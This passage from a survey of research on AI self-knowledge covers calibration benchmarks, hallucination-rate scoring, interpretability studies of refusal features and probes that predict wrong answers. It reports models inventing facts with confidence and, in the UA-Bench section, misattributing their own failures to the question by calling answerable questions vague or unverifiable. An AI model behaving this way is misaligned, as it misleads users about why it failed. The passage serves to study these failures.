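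The actual forecasts helped somewhat in ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities were useful for ranking problems but badly wrong as estimates of the chance of success. The model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. It reduced the one problem it had rated at 0.9 to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

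The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for useful ranking. There were only nine successes, and some were related, since one line of argument solved two problems and another solved three. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for these links, using the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91. This includes 0.5, so the ranking may have been no better than chance. They also had no full record of how much effort the model spent on each problem. More effort on the problems it rated highly could have made the ranking look more accurate.

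The selection may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. The list contained only problems that the model rated at 50% or higher, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts might be more accurate on problems chosen by someone else. Solving a conjecture also depends on time, tools and luck, so these results are more useful for illustrating how the scores work than for testing whether a model can detect a missing fact.

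### How difficulty affects overconfidence

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The results behind this average varied widely between tests. Most models were underconfident on science questions and on reading comprehension from the SAT, a US college admission test. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. They were also overconfident when judging answers supplied by the researchers, about half of which were false.

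These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty within one task. A model is given a person's sex and an age they have reached, and guesses their age at death. It also gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A sensible guess is very likely to be within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, but will rarely be within one year for a man of 25.

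US government life tables give the true probability for each guess. For a guess of age k and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i, having reached it),

summed over the ages from k − r to k + r. Researchers can therefore check a single stated probability without collecting hundreds of outcomes.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but they were right 10% of the time. With a margin of 20 years, it averaged 81%, and they were right 92% of the time. The models were overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have long found this hard–easy effect in people.

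Overconfidence grows with difficulty because stated confidence changes less than accuracy does. In an extreme case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose with difficulty at a slope of 0.996, close to the 1 expected if its stated confidence did not change with difficulty at all. The slope for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was 0.053. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

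The overall gap of nine points depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models. On easier questions, the same models could look well calibrated or too cautious. Likewise, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's gap of 51 points on open conjectures comes from a task on which it succeeded only a tenth of the time, so the figure would not apply to everyday questions.

LifeEval also tests a different kind of uncertainty from a missing birthday. Even a model with perfect life tables cannot know when a particular person will die, but it can estimate the odds from the details in the question. Nothing in the question about Ferrisby's birthday indicates whether the model has stored the date. Reasoning models do well on LifeEval, which shows that they can estimate odds, though some may have learned the tables in training. Their results do not show that they can detect gaps in their parametric knowledge.

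### Identifying the reason for doubt

A confidence of 30% does not show whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the fact. UA-Bench, by Ren and colleagues, tests whether models can tell these two cases apart and scores each separately. Its answerable knowledge questions normally require web search or a database, but the models had to answer without either.

To score how well a model recognises its own limits, Ren and colleagues first take the answerable questions that it failed to answer correctly. Let R be the share of these that the model labelled as beyond its abilities, and let F be the share of faulty questions to which it wrongly gave the same label. The score combines R with the precision P:

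P = R / (R + F), and score = 2PR / (P + R).

If R is 60% and F is 20%, then P is 75% and the score is 67 out of 100. Using shares instead of counts stops the larger group of questions from dominating the result.

A question the model declines also counts as one it failed to answer correctly. A model could get a perfect 100 by declining every answerable question, as long as it never gave a faulty question the same label. The score therefore needs to be read together with accuracy, which Ren and colleagues also report. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 49 on its own limits but answered only 2.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 29 and answered 32% correctly.

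When models declined to answer, they often gave the wrong reason. One question asked for the joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it frequently called the question vague or unverifiable. A user who believed them would try to reword the question instead of checking the page's edit history, which has the answer.

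More thinking did not reliably improve self-knowledge. On mathematics problems, the thinking version of the largest Qwen3 model was 80% accurate and the ordinary version 79%, but the thinking version scored 0 on recognizing its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 85. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for strong reasoning may learn to treat every problem as solvable, and then attribute their failures to the question. On knowledge questions, the thinking version scored lower than the ordinary version for the largest Qwen3 model but higher for three smaller ones.

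### Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a widely reported test by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what models know and when they decline to answer. Its factual questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the models cannot use search. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0. The net score is the total per 100 questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

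If a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining, a model with probability p of being right will score p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average by answering. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when p is above 50%. If the test deducted 3 points for a wrong answer instead of 1, p would have to be above 75%.

The company also reports a hallucination rate:

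hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not correct.

The rate's denominator includes wrong answers, refusals and partly right answers. The rate therefore differs from both the share of all questions that a model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are wrong.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which left out questions that had become too easy. The company asks each model all 3,000 questions once. The table converts the published figures into approximate results per 100 questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rest come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

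| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |

Argon failed to answer 52 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 4% of those 52, or about 2. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions they did not get right. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's net score of about 48 therefore implies about 65 right answers, with half of the remaining 35 answered wrongly. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 with 79 right answers implies 12 wrong ones, or 57% of the remaining 21. Because the published figures are rounded, its rate could be anywhere from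 about 51% to 63%.

Fable 5.2 probably has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it gets more questions right, which leaves fewer it could get wrong. A user who has just received an answer wants to know how often the model's answers are wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 4% of Argon's answers are wrong, 7% of Carbon's, 13% of Fable 5.2's and 21% of Opus 5.5's.

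Models with similar net scores can also behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported results from the original version of the test, on which Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. Argon got 50% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, Argon would lead by roughly 35 to 25. With a penalty of half a point, Astra would lead by about 54 to 46. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Argon's hallucination rate on the new version is 4%, so readers should not compare figures from the two versions.

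Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 without improving its net score. On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, that is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, which cancel out.

### What a low hallucination rate leaves out

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so such a model would have ranked fourth on net score.

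Some very small models have rates close to this. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the original version, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, at 1%. Models of this size store relatively few specialised facts, so such low rates probably mean they decline most questions.

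The rate can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

More importantly, Argon's low rate is ambiguous. Argon declined or only partly answered about 50 of every 100 questions, and readers cannot tell from the published scores how many of those it could have answered correctly. The table shows three hypothetical cases, treating all 50 as refusals.

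| Of the 50 declined questions, Argon would have got right | Share of its possible right answers withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 0.93 |
| 25 | 34% | 0.79 |
| 45 | 48% | 0.62 |

Here the AUROC treats an answer as high confidence and a refusal as low confidence. It is the average of the share of questions Argon answered among those it would have got right and the share it declined among those it would have got wrong. Argon's accuracy, hallucination rate and net score would be the same in all three cases, but in the top row it has excellent self-knowledge, while in the bottom row it is mostly just cautious.

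Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer. Ren and colleagues did this with UA-Bench. On knowledge questions, accuracy was higher when models had to answer than when they could decline, so the models had been withholding some right answers. On mathematics problems, accuracy barely changed. Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test also reveals the answers a model would have withheld, as it did with DeepSeek R1.

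When researchers force a model to answer multiple-choice questions, some of the recovered answers will be lucky guesses. The instruction to answer may also lead the model to think for longer and recall a fact it could not have produced otherwise. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking open questions several times and keeping the amount of thinking the same.

Argon appears to withhold some right answers. On the original test, it answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older and generally weaker Google model. Some of that gap may come from declining questions it could have answered, but the two models may also differ in which facts they store. Comparing Argon's answers with and without the option to decline would separate these explanations.

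## Signals inside the model that a question is familiar

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it has detected a missing fact, which its refusals do not reveal. They can look after the model has processed a question and before it produces the first word of an answer. Several teams have found signals at this point that help predict whether the answer will be right. The best understood of these respond to whether a name is familiar, but a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants.

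### Features that respond to known and unknown names

A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers, about 2,000 of them in a small model. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

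x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature, and a measures how active that feature is. Most features are inactive on any given token. The term b is the same for every token.

"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. The study counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between. It then looked for features inside the model that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse.

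Some features responded almost exclusively to one group, and the best of them did so for all four types of name. One responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, film "20 Angry Men" and song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's activity, a technique called steering:

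new x = x + αd.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

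The added patterns were about twice as large as the model's normal activity, so they may have disrupted it in unnatural ways. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-name pattern, and refusals fell sharply. Steering had similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training connects refusals to a distinction the model already makes. They also found that the unknown-name feature interferes with recall. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, bring facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the model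 knew it.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original's computation with 30 million features, and mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others on a particular prompt. They then changed the activity of those features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as the map predicted.

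The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual assistant formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation with the assistant activate this group, so the model refuses by default. Features that respond to unfamiliar names increase the group's activation. The word "sport" also activates features that make the model more likely to name a sport, but for Batkin the "can't answer" features have a stronger effect.

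Michael Jordan's name activates features related to him, which in turn activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, which suppresses the default refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to name a paper.

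Batson's name activated none of the known-answer features that the team had identified. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these features inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model then produced a title that fit Karpathy's field.

| Question | Change to the model's activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen the known-answer features | The model names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
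| Jordan's sport | Weaken the known-answer features | It sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen the unfamiliar-name features | It does not refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen the known-answer features | It gives a false answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken the known-answer features substantially | It eventually refuses |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but the failure to make the model refuse the question about Jordan does not. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take both as signs that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The study shows one way a false answer can get past a refusal mechanism, but not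 how many false answers arise this way.

### Why recognising a name is not enough

Suppose a model's training data included Maud Ferrisby's name in dozens of anthologies but never her birthday. A user asks, "Maud Ferrisby was born on which day?" In these models, the activity at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A signal at "Ferrisby" can therefore reflect only how familiar the name is, not whether the model has the date, because the model hasn't yet processed the words about her birth. Later in the question, the model could combine the name with the requested fact, but in the Karpathy case the model produced a known-answer signal without having a correct answer.

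*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses metaknowledge, or knowledge about what one knows, and concludes that a model can use a separate mechanism to answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting. Under the paper's definition, an introspective report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, so that if the state changed, the report would change too.

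The answer "I don't know Batkin's sport" is accurate, but it may depend only on the unfamiliar name. If someone could delete Jordan's sport from the model and leave everything else about him in place, any confidence that came from recognising his name would stay just as high. The model could therefore detect unfamiliar names accurately and still be unable to detect that this one fact about Jordan was missing.

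The Karpathy example is a single case, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested the same problem on about 12,000 factual prompts. A model may associate Barack Obama so strongly with Chicago that it gives the city as his birthplace. To find errors like this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the place where the answer begins and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if this changed the probabilities more than it did for the average right answer.

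Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. Associated errors are wrong answers that depend on the name in the same way as right answers do. Methods for detecting errors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. Part of this difference follows from the definition. However, right answers and associated errors also responded alike when the researchers corrupted the model's activity directly, at the name and at the last token.

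Associated errors are also more common for famous subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia visits and 14% of answers about the most visited, while other errors fell from 94% to 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. A familiarity signal can catch most mistakes about obscure subjects, but it will miss many more of the mistakes about famous ones.

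### Improbable text and gradients

A model's probabilities are another sign of unfamiliarity, one that does not depend on recognising a name. In most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the probabilities distinguished real from invented history, but the models' wording did not. The researchers checked that the Classical Chinese model had not simply memorised their real examples, and found that each complete prompt appeared at most once in its training text. The phrase describing the general Huo Qubing's march from Longxi appeared 40 times, while the words for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never appeared.

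The difference in perplexity between invented and real events grew during training. On a small set of prompts that the researchers followed through seven stages, perplexity for invented events went from 1.21 times that for real events to 1.50 times. The rate of hedging on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019 with no post-training, had a perplexity 2.51 times as high on invented events as on real ones. Yet when asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, it gave a figure of 6.6 billion. It hedged in 4.7% of its responses to unfamiliar questions and 2.7% of its responses to familiar ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons used only 30 questions for each English model and 10 for each Japanese one, and they relied on counting set phrases, so they could have missed a weak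 tendency to hedge.

This signal has a further limit when a model writes its own answer. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to events the researchers had invented. When a model invents an event itself, it usually chooses words to which it assigns a high probability. A model could therefore assign a low probability to events invented by other people without doing the same for its own.

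Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, looked for a signal in gradients instead, because they had found that internal activity can mislead a probe. When they gave a model retrieved documents with only some of the questions, its activity clearly separated questions with a document from those without one, but not right answers from wrong ones.

A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect a chosen measure of error. Training algorithms use gradients to update a model, but *GRADE* calculates them without changing any weights. In the version that works before the model answers, the measure is the entropy of the next token:

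entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the version that works after the model answers, the measure is how improbable the model found its own answer. Neither measure uses the correct answer.

The method then estimates how many different directions the suggested changes take. If the strengths of these directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, with λ₁ the largest, the version that works before the answer calculates

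effective number of directions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / λ₁.

Strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a value of 2, while four equal strengths give 4. The method divides this value by the equivalent value for the model's internal activity, which reduces the influence of the question's length. In one test, the correlation with length was 0.59 for the internal activity value alone and 0.18 for the ratio. A probe then uses the ratios from every layer to predict whether the model can answer.

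The version of *GRADE* that runs before the model answers had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 for a probe that read internal activity directly. On multiple-choice exam questions, the direct probe was slightly more accurate for all three models, though its AUROC there was close to 0.5.

*GRADE* was also more robust to rewording and added documents. But the version that runs before the model answers did markedly worse when Wang and colleagues trained it on one set of simple factual questions and tested it on another. The version that runs after the model answers transferred better.

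A model doesn't compute gradients when it answers a question, so a separate program has to compute them. That program could warn the user or start a search, but its success doesn't show that the model has access to the same information while writing.

### Whether correctness probes work on new topics

A probe can predict a model's errors just by detecting topics on which the model often makes mistakes. Testing the probe on new topics helps show whether it detects a more general signal.

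Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran this test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike the probes for hidden knowledge, which compare possible answers, theirs scored the question alone. They recorded each model's activity at the end of the question and calculated one average for the questions it went on to answer correctly and another for the rest. The difference between the averages defines a direction:

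w = average activity before right answers − average activity before wrong answers.

A new question scores higher the further the activity it produces in the model lies in this direction. The researchers calculated w using only TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and then applied it to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a predictor that used the question's text but no information from inside the model. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the six models.

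| Test questions | Internal activity | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries in which cities lie | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text-only predictor did better than the internal probe for five of the six models. A high probe score there is weak evidence that a model carries information about its own gaps, because much of a question's difficulty is apparent from its wording. The probe had a clear advantage on questions about people and cities, a smaller one on medals, and none on the word problems. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" lay at the low end of the probe's direction, below those they attempted and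 got wrong. But the probe also gave a high score to a question about the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, which Mistral 7B got wrong by ten years.

Other probes transfer much less well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On HaluEval, whose items combine a question, a passage and an answer, these probes had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47. A score below 0.5 means a probe tends to rate wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the models' activity contained information about correctness there, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one learned from TruthfulQA.

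Training probes on three datasets together and testing them on a fourth raised the scores by 23 to 42 points for three of the newer models, but by at most about 5 points for the older GPT-2 models. Probes for mathematics can transfer too, at least within the subject. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school-level word problems worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems.

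How well a probe transfers to new questions depends on the model as well as the dataset. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested probes across three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat always predicting the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on the set it was trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. Probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B on average did worse than that baseline on new sets.

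Kazei also compared the probes with predictors that used only the question. On PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, Llama's probe beat the best of these predictors by 25 points, and Qwen's probe did so by 4. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 6 points, so size does not explain Llama's larger gain. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's post-training, which included teaching the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. This is plausible, but the Llama and Qwen families differ in many other ways.

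### From a readable signal to one the model uses

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers need to change the signal and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Kazei did this with two directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one that separated refusals from wrong answers and one that separated right answers from the rest.

Pushing the model's internal activity towards refusal made 97% of previously wrong replies begin with refusal wording, typically a phrase such as "As of". Only 30% became actual refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with these words, without changing its internal activity, produced about the same share of refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct. The refusal direction therefore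 affects how a reply begins but has little effect on whether the model can produce the fact. Pushing along the direction for correctness had no consistent effect.

Qwen's refusals also had little to do with missing facts. All 147 were on questions about events after the model's training, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. Qwen tries to answer by default and refuses when something in the question prompts it to, which is the reverse of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works. A mechanism found in one model may therefore be absent from another.

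Even a signal that affects refusals may have little influence on what a model reports about itself. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know, and strengthening the name features shifted its answers only slightly. In an earlier Gemma model, the team found a feature that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 among questions the model did not refuse, so the model answered some questions despite an internal sign that it would get them wrong.

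Training can strengthen the connection between a model's internal signals and its refusals, provided those signals distinguish errors from correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* describes training models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly and still answer those they had got right. The models learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had produced errors with no strong association, but only 33% of those that had produced associated errors, where the internal activity looked much like successful recall.

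## What a model's stated confidence is based on

Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of Maud Ferrisby, a minor poet, and puts its chance of answering correctly at 20%. The number could come from the model's own state, if its probability is spread thinly over many dates. It could come from the model's record, if it learned in training that it usually gets minor poets' birthdays wrong. Or it could come from a general sense of difficulty, because hardly anyone knows the birthdays of minor poets. All three give a reasonable number here. But if the model had memorised Ferrisby's biography, only an estimate based on its own state would be higher.

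### How to separate the three bases

Researchers can train two models, A and B, on the same record of which questions A answered correctly, then have both predict A's results on new questions. How far the new questions are from the training topics matters, as does whether A and B answer different ones correctly.

| Basis of A's confidence | On unfamiliar topics | Where only one of A and B is right |
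|---|---|---|
| A's own state | A's predictions stay useful | A predicts its own results better than B does |
| A's record on similar questions | A's predictions get worse | A has no advantage over B |
| General difficulty | A's predictions stay useful | A has no advantage, and both predict badly |

A model's confidence can look like self-knowledge when it reflects only how hard a question is for models in general, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On those questions, anything that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's.

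### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested how confidence changes with distance from the training topics. They used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to choose an option without reasoning first. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to every option, and defined its accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct one.

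Each model was first asked to state its chance of being right without answering the question. The correlation between these numbers and accuracy averaged 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each model was then trained, with a probe at the end of the network, to predict its accuracy. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and every set of questions.

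Part of this gain may come from replacing a stated number with a probe's output, because the two measurements differ in format as well as training. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so the predictions about each model's answers came from a modified copy of that model.

To find out what the trained confidence was based on, Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency:

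consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one option. It does not depend on which option is right.

The medical models trained on questions about subjects such as anatomy and surgery, and the test covered ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology. The arithmetic models trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, and the test used easy multiplication, so it was much closer to the training questions. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four-option questions.

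| Test | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new subjects | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, similar problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The other models generally followed the same pattern. On academic and medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27. But when the models trained on arithmetic predicted their results on academic and medical questions, their confidence also correlated more strongly with consistency.

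Arithmetic and medicine differ in other ways besides their distance from the training questions, so Yax and colleagues also measured distance directly. They used a separate model to estimate how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

The order in which the models learned also supports the idea that their confidence has two separate bases. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On academic and medical questions, it later came to match accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions but not for new topics, because the models had learned how well they did on particular questions.

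Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model would be reading its own state. They call tracking accuracy "third-person", because an outsider could learn the same thing by watching the model take tests. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The probe was therefore probably not just copying the answer probabilities that form at the end of the network.

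The "first-person" interpretation still needs a comparison between models, because Yax and colleagues did not train one model to predict another's accuracy. If most models give concentrated answers to the same questions, a model could predict its own consistency from the wording of the question, without using information about its internal state. The results also may not carry over to current assistants. The models were small and quantised (their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory), and they chose from only four or ten options. Open questions allow many more answers, and a model that reasons first may change its answer.

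### Why confident errors go undetected

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Then

H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168,

and consistency is 1 − 0.168 / ln 4 ≈ 0.88. Accuracy is only 0.01.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
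| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Confidence based on consistency would be the same for the first two questions. It would also be far higher for the question the model almost always gets wrong than for the one it gets right 40% of the time. On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B made this mistake, greatly overestimating its accuracy on many questions that it almost always got wrong. It never predicted less than the 25% expected from guessing.

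Consistency is still a useful guide when a model knows a subject well, because most of its consistent answers are then right. It fails when the model has learned an error from its training text, since a model may learn a false statement as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, but that goes further than their evidence. Gekhman and colleagues' probes sometimes ranked a right answer first even when the model never gave it, though someone had to supply that answer for the probe to rank.

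Semantic entropy, developed in 2023 and 2024, applies a similar idea to open questions. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method as sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about Ferrisby ten times, giving "9 March" four times, "March 9" three times and "14 June" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09. Semantic entropy groups the first two because they mean the same thing, which gives 0.61 and better reflects how much the answers disagree about the date. But like a simple count of matching answers, it cannot detect a wrong date that the model repeats every time.

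*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four types of error-detection method on wrong answers that models repeated across samples, and all four performed poorly. Detection improved significantly when the researchers added information from a second model's internal activity. Different models often repeat different errors, so a second model can provide evidence of these mistakes that the first model's internal state lacks.

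### Confidence as readiness to commit

A stated confidence may also reflect how likely a model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

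This gap could appear even if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that commits whenever its confidence passes a threshold will make choices that its confidence predicts well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the model's answer probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted the choice to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median 0.49).

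The test depends on answer probabilities being a good measure of the model's evidence. They were a good measure for these four models but a weaker one for the reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The result fits Yax and colleagues' findings, since a model that consistently prefers one answer is likely to maintain it. Neither experiment shows that such a preference is based on good evidence.

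### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own state that an outside observer lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested for this by training two models on the same 30,000 examples of one model's behaviour. Without first writing out the response, the models then predicted simple properties of that model's responses to new prompts, such as the second character it would write or whether it would choose an even number.

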